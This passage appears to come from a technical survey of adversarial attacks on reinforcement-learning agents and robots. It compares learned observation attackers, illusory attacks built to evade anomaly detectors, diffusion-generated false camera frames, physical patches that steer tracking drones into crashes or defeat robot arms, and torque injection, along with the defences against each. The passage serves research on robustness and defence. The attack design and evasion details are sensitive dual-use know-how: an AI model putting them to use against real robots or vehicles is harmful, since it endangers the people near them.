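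More encouragingly, the same paper shows that the return lost to an attack is bounded by how much the policy's output can change within the budget. This bound justifies smoothness regularisation. However, the paper offered no practical way to train an attacker that minimises long-run return, so its defences had only been tested against weaker attacks.

### How the trained attackers search

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a second neural network to attack the victim. This network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation to the victim's observation, which is clipped to the budget. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, using the victim's rewards with the sign reversed. Later papers call this attack SA-RL. It does not use the victim's gradients,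 but training the attacker requires a simulator and a working copy of the victim.

Their tests used four simulated robots, whose undefended policies they had also trained with PPO. The figures are average returns over 50 episodes, with a maximum-norm budget for each robot:

| Robot (number of readings) | Budget | No attack | Critic-gradient attack | Robust Sarsa | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
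| Hopper (11) | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,464 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d (17) | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,424 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,761 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant (111) | 0.15 | 5,687 | 4,934 | 268 | −872 |

Robust Sarsa, the strongest attack from the 2020 paper, trains its own critic and made the robots more or less stop. The trained attacker made HalfCheetah and Ant run backwards, which is why their returns are negative. The critic-gradient column matters for the defences in the previous section because Schott and colleagues used attacks from the same family in training. On Ant, the critic-gradient attack removed only 13% of the return.

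SA-RL works poorly on camera images because its output must be as large as the observation. For a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, the attacking network would have to learn 7,056 outputs by trial and error. Sun and colleagues avoided this with PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), which divides the attack between a director and an actor. The director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the direction in which to push the victim's decision. The actor, which needs no training, then uses the victim's gradients to find the false observation that pushes the decision furthest in that direction. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director outputs at most 18 numbers instead of 7,056.

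Sun and colleagues proved that at least one of the most damaging policies an attacker can induce in the victim lies on the outer boundary of the set of inducible policies, where no allowed perturbation would push further in the same direction. The director therefore has to search only over directions, not distances. The proof applies to an ideal search, but in practice the director and the actor are both approximate. PA-AD also has the disadvantage that its actor requires white-box access, which SA-RL does not need.

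Sun and colleagues reported that PA-AD outperformed earlier attacks in every environment they tried. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) retested the attacks on the four robots and got more mixed results. They trained two versions of each attacker, one with PPO and one with the SAC algorithm. Against undefended PPO agents, a version of SA-RL did the most damage on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. PA-AD did the most damage on Ant, where it reduced the return to −404, compared with 511 for the stronger SA-RL version. This is roughly what one would expect from PA-AD's design, since Ant has 111 readings and only eight motors.

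Both attackers can choose a completely different perturbation at each step, so they are still per-step attacks even though they plan ahead. They need the same access to the sensor data as the gradient attacks.

### Alternating training and memory

An agent can also train against a learned attacker. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from the 2021 paper, trains the agent against a fixed attacker, then the attacker against a fixed agent, and repeats.

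During the agent's turn, the attacker falsifies the true state by a fixed rule, and the agent sees only the result. Zhang and colleagues showed that this makes the agent's task a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the best policy generally depends on past observations and actions. Their example is a small grid with a target and several traps, where the attacker may report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position. An agent that performed perfectly without an attack repeatedly walked into a trap when attacked. This agent used a lookup table instead of a neural network, so oversensitive gradients could not have caused its failure. A controller with eight internal memory states earned close to the full reward under the same attack. An agent that remembers its starting cell and its moves can rule out many of the cells it might be shown.

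For the robots, the researchers gave the policy memory with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from step to step. The next table shows average returns without an attack and under the most damaging of six attack types, which together included hundreds of attackers. For each method, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, worst | Ant, no attack | Ant, worst |
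|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 5,609 | −886 | 5,696 | −513 |
| Smoothness regularisation | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 5,417 | 2,170 | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 | 5,612 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and regularisation | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Memory alone, in the form of an LSTM, gave almost no protection. An agent that has never met false readings has no incentive to learn to check one reading against another, and the LSTM gives an attacker one more network to exploit. Memory helped a little when combined with alternating training against an attacker, and the large gain came from adding smoothness regularisation as well. Regularisation and alternating training seem to address different weaknesses. Regularisation makes the network less sensitive to small changes, while alternating training changes the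 agent's strategy, for instance by keeping it further from traps. On Hopper, stronger regularisation could not replace alternating training. At the highest setting tested, the return without an attack fell to 1,436, and the agent was still less robust than those trained with ATLA.

The result that reduces the attacker's task to an ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the victim has no memory. Against an agent with memory, the best attacker must also track what the agent has already seen, so in the rows with memory, the worst return found is a less reliable guide to the worst return possible.

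### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training two networks in turn roughly doubles the number of simulated steps. Liang, Sun and colleagues addressed this cost in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022). Their method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), trains an extra critic to estimate the return under the worst attack. In outline, it satisfies

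$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that some allowed false reading could make the policy take in the next state. A mathematical relaxation of the network gives bounds on this set, so nobody has to train an attacker or run one in the environment. For the rover, driving on is one of the actions that an attacker could induce at the edge. The worst-case value of swerving is therefore 6, compared with the ordinary critic's 96. WocaR then trains the policy on a mixture of the two values, along with a regularisation penalty.

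WocaR also works with deep Q-networks. ATLA and PA-ATLA (ATLA trained against PA-AD) have no published version for these networks because alternating training would take too much computation. WocaR's weakness is that its relaxation can give loose bounds, in which case $A_{\mathrm{adv}}$ includes actions that no attacker could induce and the agent prepares for attacks that cannot happen.

Nakanishi and colleagues took the idea further with VALT (virtual alternative training), which they built on SAC. PPO learns only from runs of the current policy, whereas SAC reuses stored experience and so needs far fewer simulated steps. Stored experience fits badly with alternating training, however, because the attacker has to learn against a fixed agent and the agent keeps changing. VALT avoids training a separate attacker by reinforcement learning. Since the attacker's reward is the agent's with the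 sign reversed, so is its value function, and one critic can serve both. The attacker then follows from a formula:

$$\nu(\tilde s\mid s)\;\propto\;p(\tilde s\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(-V(s,\tilde s)/\alpha\big)$$

Here $p$ is uniform random noise within the budget, $V(s,\tilde s)$ is the expected return when the true state is $s$ and the policy receives $\tilde s$, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the attacker favour damaging readings more strongly. Suppose three readings give expected returns of 16, 10 and 6. At $\alpha=4$, the attacker shows them about 6%, 25% and 69% of the time. At $\alpha=1$, it shows the worst one 98% of the time. VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate this distribution, while VALT-EPS mixes uniform noise with the worst reading a PGD-style search finds.

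The retest by Nakanishi and colleagues gives the most recent comparable scores for all these methods. Each cell shows the average return without an attack, followed by the lowest average under any of the attacks tested, including both versions of SA-RL and PA-AD:

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,917 / −128 | 3,018 / 871 | 3,895 / 540 | 5,628 / −404 |
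| PPO, smoothness regularisation | 5,613 / 2,839 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| ATLA | 5,082 / 3,504 | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,137 / 3,235 | 2,522 / 1,020 | 3,370 / 1,625 | 5,350 / 2,700 |
| WocaR | 4,388 / 1,566 | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 5,501 / −637 |
| SAC | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC, smoothness regularisation | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
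| VALT-EPS | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

VALT-EPS has the best worst-case score on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but plain smoothness regularisation does better on Walker2d (with SAC) and Ant (with PPO). VALT's clearer advantage is that it needed fewer simulated steps than ATLA, 1 million against 10 million on HalfCheetah and 3 million against 20 million on Ant. The scores come from the median agent for each method over 20 episodes, and many of the standard deviations exceed 1,000, so the smaller differences mean little. The team also ran its competitors' methods itself and may not have shown them at their best, which is a reason for some caution about WocaR's collapse on Ant in particular.

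A worst-case score is only the lowest found so far, and later tests can find a lower one. In the original 2021 paper, ATLA with memory and regularisation had a worst case of 4,806 on HalfCheetah and 3,765 on Ant. In the retest, the scores were 3,504 and 2,408. The retrained agents may be weaker, or the newer attacks may be stronger.

Trained attackers are not always the strongest. On Ant, PGD through the agent's own critic did more damage to both VALT agents than any of the four trained attackers. Nakanishi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's estimate of long-term return, which can make a simple gradient attack nearly as strong as an optimal one. The rover example suggests why VALT agents are especially exposed. A critic trained under attack would estimate the value of swerving at near 6, so even an attacker looking at one observation would choose it. A practical precaution is to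 deploy the robot without its critic.

### Attacks that stay statistically plausible

All the attackers so far have a norm budget, which serves partly as a measure of how noticeable an attack is. It is a poor measure when an agent sees a whole sequence, because a robot might receive readings that are each within 0.15 of the truth but together describe a trunk jerking back and forth in a way that no torque could cause. One way memory can help is by letting the agent check for such inconsistencies, which is also the basis of anomaly detection.

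Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, replaced the norm with a limit on detectability. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution over sequences of observations and actions that the agent would experience without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under attacker $\nu$. An illusory attack minimises the return subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\Vert\,\rho_\nu)=\mathbb E_{\rho}\big[\log\rho-\log\rho_\nu\big]\le\epsilon$$

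The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the left measures how easily a statistical test can tell the distributions apart. Here $\epsilon$ limits detectability, not the size of a perturbation. At $\epsilon=0$ the attack is a perfect illusion, and no test on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

The simplest example has one step and two starting states, A and B, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Without an attack, the agent earns 1 on average. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts this to 0, but the agent then sees A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. The divergence from the expected distribution is $\tfrac13\ln 2\approx0.23$ per episode, so after 20 episodes the evidence typically favors an attack by about 100 to 1. In a perfect illusion, the attacker reports the wrong state every time the true state is A and half the time it is B. The agent then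 sees A with probability $\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=\tfrac13$, the same as without an attack, so it can't detect the attack. It still sees the true state in a third of episodes, and its average return is 1/6, only slightly higher than under the detectable attack.

These attacks need randomness in the environment to go undetected. If the starting state, the physics and the policy were all fully predictable, the agent could expect only the true sequence of observations, so a perfect illusion could do no harm. Real environments are rarely that predictable, but a designer can narrow what the robot should expect to see, for example with an accurate model of its own motion, so that fewer false sequences would go undetected.

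Training such an attacker is harder than training SA-RL because it must condition on the true state and on everything the victim has seen and done to keep each false observation consistent with the previous ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained it with a penalty on the divergence, which the algorithm raises when the attack exceeds the limit and lowers when the attack is below it. On standard benchmark tasks, the resulting attacks remained effective against victims equipped with leading anomaly detectors, which caught earlier types of attack. In a small study, people also found illusory attacks significantly harder to spot. The comparison assumes that the victim cannot see its true rewards while in use, which is usually true for a deployed robot.

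The result exposes a gap in a sensible defence that combines randomised smoothing with a detector. Smoothing can absorb small perturbations, and the detector can catch large ones and trigger an emergency response. But an illusory attack may be too large for smoothing to absorb and still be undetectable.

### False images from a diffusion model

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that illusory attacks did not scale to camera images. It also reports that the noise added by norm-limited attacks rarely changes what an image shows. In a driving simulator, PGD could alter every pixel by up to 15 of its 255 brightness levels without changing where the pedestrians appeared. Newer defences exploit this weakness by cleaning the image before it reaches the policy.

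The SHIFT attack generates false images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in stages. The model is trained on ordinary runs to produce a believable next frame from the last four frames and actions. During an attack, two adjustments steer each stage. The first follows the gradient of the victim's Q-value towards images that make the victim choose an action with a low value in the true state. The second keeps the image looking normal by reducing the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and restore normal frames, which restores abnormal ones badly.

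SHIFT-O generates false frames that continue from the true history. When a car approaches a crosswalk, it can remove only the pedestrian from the scene, although someone who remembers the previous frame might notice the disappearance. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames that the victim has already seen, and can show the car past the crosswalk when it has not yet passed it. Its frames agree with one another but drift from reality. Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that attackers face a trilemma, because existing methods achieve only two of three aims: changing the meaning of the scene, agreeing with what the agent has seen, and staying close to the truth. Norm-limited noise does not change the meaning of the scene.

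In Freeway, a video game about crossing a busy road, an undefended agent scores 34.1 without an attack. The table shows results against DP-DQN, a defence that combines a diffusion-based cleaner with a cautious policy:

| Attack on every frame | Return | Actions changed | Reconstruction error | Similarity to true frame (SSIM, maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 0.746 |
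| PA-AD, 1/255 | 30.8 | 6.5% | 3.47 | 0.996 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 | 0.589 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.990 |

SHIFT does far more damage than PA-AD here, and its images look closer to normal. The reconstruction error somewhat overstates SHIFT's realism, because the attack uses the same autoencoder for guidance that the researchers use to measure realism. In the driving simulator, DP-DQN scored 18.8 under SHIFT-O and 4.8 under SHIFT-I, while an undefended agent scored 40.3 without an attack.

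Sun, Liu and colleagues claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers returns by more than half in various environments, but their results are more mixed. When SHIFT-O attacked every frame in Freeway, DP-DQN still achieved 64% of the undefended agent's normal score. When SHIFT-O could attack only a quarter of frames, another diffusion-based defence, DMBP, scored 31.0 in Freeway and 65.4 in the shooting game Doom, compared with 34.1 and 75.4 for an undefended agent without an attack. SHIFT-I remained more effective at the lower frequency, but the setting limits only how often it steers the victim. It still replaces all the remaining frames to continue the false sequence.

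The attacker must also know the policy, its Q-values and every defence, see the true frame in real time, and replace it before the policy acts. Sun, Liu and colleagues call the method policy-agnostic because one diffusion model can be used against several victims in the same environment, but guiding the model still requires each victim's Q-values.

Both lines of work suggest that anomaly detection has limits. A detector that examines frames separately can catch added noise but may miss a realistic false scene. One that also compares successive frames may catch SHIFT-O, because objects vanish, but can miss SHIFT-I, because its false sequence is self-consistent. Even more sophisticated analysis of the same data cannot detect a perfect illusion. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend hardware-level and system-level protection alongside better detectors. Sun, Liu and colleagues note that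 a single true observation can expose SHIFT-I if it arrives before the harm is done. For example, a wheel sensor on a separate channel could show that the car has not yet travelled far enough to have passed the crosswalk.

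## Attacks on what a camera sees

An attacker can alter pixels in software on their way from the camera to the policy, as PGD and the diffusion attack do. An attacker can also change the scene itself with a printed picture or a projected light pattern, which the camera then records accurately. This physical approach needs no access to the robot's electronics, but it gives the attacker less control. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an attack on robot arms, the attacker may place one patch in the robot's view but cannot alter the network, its training data, the robot's state or its instructions. The usual perturbation budget also doesn't suit a patch, because a software attack typically changes every pixel slightly, whereas a patch can change some pixels completely and leaves the others alone.

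*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) compares both methods on the same small wheeled robot, which followed a track by camera. Its network had learned to steer from labelled images, not by reinforcement learning. Each attack was tested in ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. PGD, running inside the robot's software, shifted the steering value by 0.42 on average. False lane lines from a projector shifted it by 0.27 without access to the software.

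The gap between 0.42 and 0.27 is hard to interpret. The PGD budget was large, equivalent to about 57 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. Under the published settings, the ten gradient steps together could move each input by at most a tenth of that budget from a random starting point, so much of the perturbation was probably noise. PGD also slowed the control loop, but this explains little of the effect, because attacks that only delayed or dropped frames shifted the steering by less than 0.1. The test covered the whole loop on a real vehicle, but its main measure was steering deviation, not how often the robot left the track.

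### A printed pattern against a toy robot

Pan and colleagues attacked a policy trained with reinforcement learning. They trained a deep Q-network to drive an Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera, around a closed playground. At each step the robot could go forward, turn left or turn right. It earned 3 points for moving forward and lost 10 for hitting anything. An episode ended when the robot hit the wall or after 200 steps. The researchers tried to make the network choose the action with the lowest estimated value for the original image, which could lead to a collision.

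A perturbation that works on a stored image may fail on paper. The camera adds noise and shifts colours, the printer can't reproduce every colour, and nobody can mount a sheet at exactly the planned position and angle. Pan and colleagues therefore optimised the pattern $q$ over many random variations of one image $I$:

$$\min_q\;\sum_{i,j} L\Big(\pi\big(\tau_j(m_i(I,q))\big),\,a'\Big)$$

Here $a'$ is the target action and $L$ is small when the policy favours it. Each $m_i$ pastes a different rectangle of the pattern into the image, and each $\tau_j$ changes the contrast, brightness or rotation. Using different rectangles makes parts of the pattern work on their own, so the team could print the whole pattern, cut out a random part and mount that.

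They mounted the patch at five positions relative to the robot and turned the robot through 50 viewing angles, from 60 degrees on one side to 60 degrees on the other. The table shows how often the attack succeeded over all angles:

| Attacker's access | Front | Left | Right | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 55% | 33% | 37% | 42% | 48% |
| Queries only | 50% | 29% | 31% | 33% | 38% |

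Knowing the network raised the success rate surprisingly little, from 36% for the query-based attack to 43% for the white-box attack, averaged over the five positions. The pattern's position affected success more, even though the random rectangles and rotations were meant to keep the pattern effective when misplaced.

These percentages are calculated over viewing angles rather than whole journeys, and Pan and colleagues give no collision rate. Their table also doesn't include an ordinary printed picture for comparison, which matters because the agent has only three actions to choose from, so an unfamiliar object might sometimes produce the target action by chance.

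The drop from simulation to hardware appears large, but its size is unknown because the playground task had no simulated version. The nearest comparison is TORCS, a driving simulator, where a query-based attack of the same family reduced total reward by 95%. On the robot, the query-based patch worked at half the angles in its best mounting position. These results aren't directly comparable, because one measures lost reward and the other measures induced actions on a different task. Printing, lighting and viewing angle could plausibly explain a loss, and the spread in results between mounting positions shows that geometry is at least one cause.

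### One perturbation for many frames

The method in the robot experiment came from attacks that Pan and colleagues had developed to save computation in software. These "online sequential" attacks collect the first $k$ frames of a run, average the gradients over them, and add the resulting perturbation to every later frame. The table gives the total reward over the first 500 frames of TORCS, where the agent earned 571 without an attack. The budget was 0.05 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

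| Perturbation | White-box | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| New for every frame | 5.8 | 11.9 |
| One, from the first 10 frames | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| One, from the first 60 frames | 22.6 | 27.4 |

A single perturbation reused on every frame was almost as destructive as a new one for each frame, while random noise under the same budget did no harm. An attacker who must keep the perturbation constant therefore isn't necessarily weak.

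The choice of frames also matters. Pan and colleagues picked 12 of the first 60 frames according to how widely the network's Q-values differed between actions. A wide spread means the choice of action matters a great deal at that moment. A perturbation from the 12 frames with the widest spread cut the reward to 30, while one from the 12 with the narrowest spread left it at 303.

A sampling method that concentrates on the pixels with large gradients needed about 5,900 queries per frame, compared with 14,112 for the plain method. Estimating gradients for twelve frames this way took about 71,000 queries for the whole run, and the reward still fell to 29. Estimating a new gradient for each of 500 frames by the plain method would take about 7 million queries.

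Reuse worked less well elsewhere. In the racing game Enduro, at the smaller of two budgets, a new perturbation for each frame cut the score from 43 to 2, but a reused one only to 27. On HalfCheetah, which has joint readings instead of a camera, reuse had no effect at the smaller budget, although new white-box perturbations removed more than half the reward. At twice that budget, reuse removed over 80% of the reward. A likely reason is that successive views of a road resemble one another, while joint readings vary across their whole range with every stride.

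### Why a physical pattern is correlated over time

A reused software perturbation stays on the same pixels, like a mark on the lens. A printed object stays in the same place in the world, so it moves across the image as the robot moves. If $C(s)$ is the camera's image of state $s$, and $C(s,q)$ is the image with the pattern $q$ in the scene, the perturbation at each step is

$$p_t=C(s_t,q)-C(s_t)$$

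The attacker chooses $q$ once, and the robot's position then determines every $p_t$. In a simple camera, an object of width $w$ at distance $d$ spans $fw/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f=300$, a patch 25 centimetres wide spans 75 pixels at one metre and 150 at half a metre, so it fills four times the area. When the robot turns, the patch shifts sideways in the image, and a gripper in front of the patch hides part of it.

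A limit on the change per step therefore suits a printed pattern poorly. The pattern stays fixed in the scene for the whole episode, but in the image a pixel at the patch's edge can change from bare table to bright print between two frames, which may exceed any small limit $\delta$. The attacker can't choose that change or reverse it at a useful moment. Instead, the attacker is restricted by needing one pattern to work from every viewpoint the robot passes through. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) handles this by optimising a patch on a target object over several viewpoints together.

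The robot's reactions also affect the attack. If the pattern makes the robot turn away, it leaves the camera's view and the robot may recover. If the pattern draws the robot closer, it grows in the image and may become more effective.

Unlike paper, a projected picture can change between two camera frames, so its reversal time could in principle be a single step. But to use this speed, the attacker would have to know what the camera sees at each moment. Nguyen and colleagues instead left their false lane lines on for the full eight seconds.

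### Tracking drones and robot arms

Most of the recent physical tests used controllers that were not trained with reinforcement learning. They are still relevant because the patches exploit how a network turns an image into a decision, which a policy trained with reinforcement learning also does. The success rates are less informative about such policies, since a policy that has practised recovering from its own mistakes might cope better.

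*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacks drones that follow a person. The drone's object tracker, a neural network, draws a box around the person in each frame, and its controller flies the drone forward or backward to keep the box the same size. The attacker opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. The controller then flies the drone closer, as it would if the person had moved away.

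The final distance follows from the camera formula. A person of size $s_h$ at the starting distance $d_0$ spans $fs_h/d_0$ pixels. Under attack, the box covers a fraction $r$ of an umbrella of size $s_u$, and the drone stops when the two lengths match:

$$\frac{r f s_u}{d}=\frac{f s_h}{d_0}\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=r\,\frac{s_u}{s_h}\,d_0$$

If the umbrella is 0.6 times the person's size and the box covers half of it, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 3.6 metres. It comes closer still if $r$ falls as the drone approaches and the camera sees the pattern in more detail. Xie and colleagues optimised some patterns to have this property by simulating the whole approach. In tests on the two trackers these patterns were made for, the drone reached crash distance, half a metre, from every starting point. Patterns without the property never brought it that close. In these tests, an experimenter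 carried the drone forward by hand until the box regained its original size, instead of letting the drone fly autonomously.

The team then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing their software. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, and never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir, which follow at about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. Only one of the umbrellas fooled all three drones. Its pattern had a roughly human shape, and the team had optimised it without simulating the approach. Simulating the approach made the attack strongest against known trackers, but seems to have also made it more specific to them.

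For robot arms, the best-measured results are still simulated. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested five policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. The paper does not describe any of them as trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers optimised a patch 25 centimetres square against one policy, FastWAM, and then used it unchanged on the other four. In each run, the patch lay under an object that the arm had to move, while the simulator rendered it correctly from every camera position. The table shows how often the arm completed its task in 400 runs per condition:

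| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% |

The random patch, an unoptimised square of coloured noise, is the control that the toy-robot experiment lacked. It accounts for more than half the loss on FastWAM and between 12% and 24% on the other four policies, so most of the damage to those four comes from the optimised pattern.

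Placement also had a large effect. With the same patch at three fixed places on the table, success rates ranged from 50% to 91%. In six two-object tasks, the researchers also moved the patch from the first object to the second. Only 10 of 300 runs then succeeded, but in 87% of the failures the arm had still handled the first object correctly. An attacker can therefore choose which part of a task fails by moving the same patch.

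Evidence from real arms is more limited. Liu and colleagues report that their printed patches disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rate. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes three tasks on a real arm, each repeated three times, with a patch made without access to the victim. The robot failed the task in every run. The patch worked wherever the researchers put it, which contradicts the placement results of Liu and colleagues, but that observation rests on three trials. The same paper notes that smoothed movements and mechanical slack on a real robot can partly offset wrong decisions, so the robot may still complete its task when a patch changes the network's output.

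### Second sensors

A printed pattern changes how a scene looks but not how far away things are. A laser rangefinder on the tracking drone would still measure four metres to the umbrella, regardless of the size of the tracker's box, and the controller could stop the drone from approaching. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured how much such a sensor would help. The DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed, and Xie and colleagues suspect that it verifies the tracker's state in a way the two lighter drones do not. But it also started six times farther away, which may be why it never crashed.

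A second sensor helps only if it responds differently to the attack. A second camera doesn't, because the patch appears in both images from consistent angles. FastWAM used a fixed camera, a wrist camera and readings of the arm's position, but its success rate still fell from 95.5% to 35.3%.

Feeding data from a different sensor into the same network may not be enough either. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a small TurtleBot3 robot navigated with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on camera images and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. A printed patch on the floor triggered movements chosen by the attacker, even though the network still received correct distances from the LiDAR. The attacker had corrupted the policy during training, so the result does not show how a clean policy would behave. A separate rule that stops the robot whenever the LiDAR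 detects an obstacle ahead would not depend on what the network had learned. That rule has limits too, since Cao and colleagues studied physical attacks on combined camera and LiDAR perception in 2021.

### Checks over time

Software attacks often leave traces that a monitor can detect. On the small wheeled robot, PGD increased the processing time per frame by 3,360%, cut the frame rate by 68.5% and often made the steering oscillate rapidly. The projected lane lines changed the frame rate by only 4% and added no processing time. A monitor of the computer's load would therefore detect PGD running on board, but not the projector.

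Checks on the content of the images do better against a naive physical attack. Xie and colleagues tested two such checks on recorded video. PercepGuard examines whether the tracker's box has changed over the last ten frames as a pedestrian's would. VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate object detector and follows the person's pose. The table shows how often each raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers:

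| Check | Normal tracking | Umbrella attack | Attack designed to evade the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

An attacker who knows about PercepGuard can evade it almost entirely by designing a pattern that produces a box with human proportions. VOGUES holds up better, but it raised an alarm for 66.3% of frames with an ordinary umbrella, so its operator would soon want to switch it off. Evading the checks reduced the attack's effectiveness by about 10 percentage points at most. A third check, VisionGuard, looks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's motion. In a simulated flight, it missed the attack at every threshold tried, because the drone approached as smoothly as it would when following someone on foot.

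These checks detect inconsistency, but a fixed object in the scene is consistent. Memory can still help against an attack that has to hide something. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed patches on road signs against four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect, and the other two worked every time. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. The test measured only whether the car recognised the sign, not how it drove.

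This appears to be partly because these cars remember a sign, once detected, until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the attacker had an independent 90% chance of success at each of 20 moments, the whole attack would succeed only $0.9^{20}\approx12\%$ of the time. Because the pattern stays the same from frame to frame, its successes and failures tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably higher.

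The same memory makes a false sign easier to plant, since one detection is enough. An attacker with a 10% chance of causing a false detection at each of 20 independent moments would succeed 88% of the time. A robot that should never miss an obstacle can reasonably remember every one it detects. But if false obstacles are also dangerous, the robot needs a second source of evidence before it acts on a new one.

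### Training on varied scenes

Varied training images prepare a network for ordinary changes in appearance, but an attack can lie outside that variety. Nguyen and colleagues trained their steering network on mirrored images and on images with random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The projected lines still changed the steering because they looked like real lane markings, which the network had learned to follow. To resist them, the network would need training examples in which some of the lines on the road are false, rather than more variation in colour. It would also need some evidence, such as a map or its own earlier path, to distinguish the false lines from the real ones.

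The random-patch column above roughly indicates how much more varied training data alone could help against patches. Training with unfamiliar printed squares on the table might recover the success that a random patch removes, which is a large part of the loss for FastWAM but less than a quarter for the other four policies. Recovering the rest would probably require adversarial training with optimised patches, seen from many viewpoints and placed near the objects that matter. Liu and colleagues tested neither kind of training. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or certified defence designed for object trackers, since existing methods mostly protect classifiers.

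## Torque injection and other attacks on actions

An action attack interferes with a robot after its policy has chosen an action, in the software, the wiring or the motor. The next observation shows where the robot's leg actually went, but the policy can correct the error only through the same motors, so a second sensor does not help.

Attackers also have to find the most damaging change differently, because altered torques act through the physics rather than the policy network, and neither the real world nor most simulators provide a gradient. They can instead use a critic's gradient, as FGM_QAC does, or try many changes and see how badly the robot walks.

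### One fixed error for each joint

Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, used trial and error. They multiply the torque at each joint $i$ by a constant that stays the same for the whole episode:

$$a'_{i,t}=(1+\delta_i)\,a_{i,t},\qquad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

With $\delta=0.3$ at a knee joint, the motor delivers 13 newton metres when the policy commands 10, −5.2 when it commands −4, and 0 when it commands 0. The errors are 3, −1.2 and 0. The attacker sets one number per joint, and the policy's own commands then determine the size and direction of the error at each step, much as a robot's route determines how a printed patch appears in its camera.

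To score a candidate set of errors, the researchers ran 100 simulated walks and averaged the returns. They compared three ways of choosing candidates:

- Random search draws every $\delta_i$ at random within the budget and keeps the set with the lowest return.
- Numerical gradient descent nudges one joint at a time, measures how the return changes, and moves all the joints in the harmful direction.
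- Differential evolution keeps a population of candidates and combines them. It takes the best set so far and adds a scaled difference between two other sets. If the best set has 0.4 at one hip, the other two have 0.3 and 0.1, and the scale is 0.6, the new value is $0.4+0.6\times0.2=0.52$, which the budget cuts to 0.5. The method then mixes the new values with those of an existing candidate and replaces that candidate if the mixture is at least as damaging.

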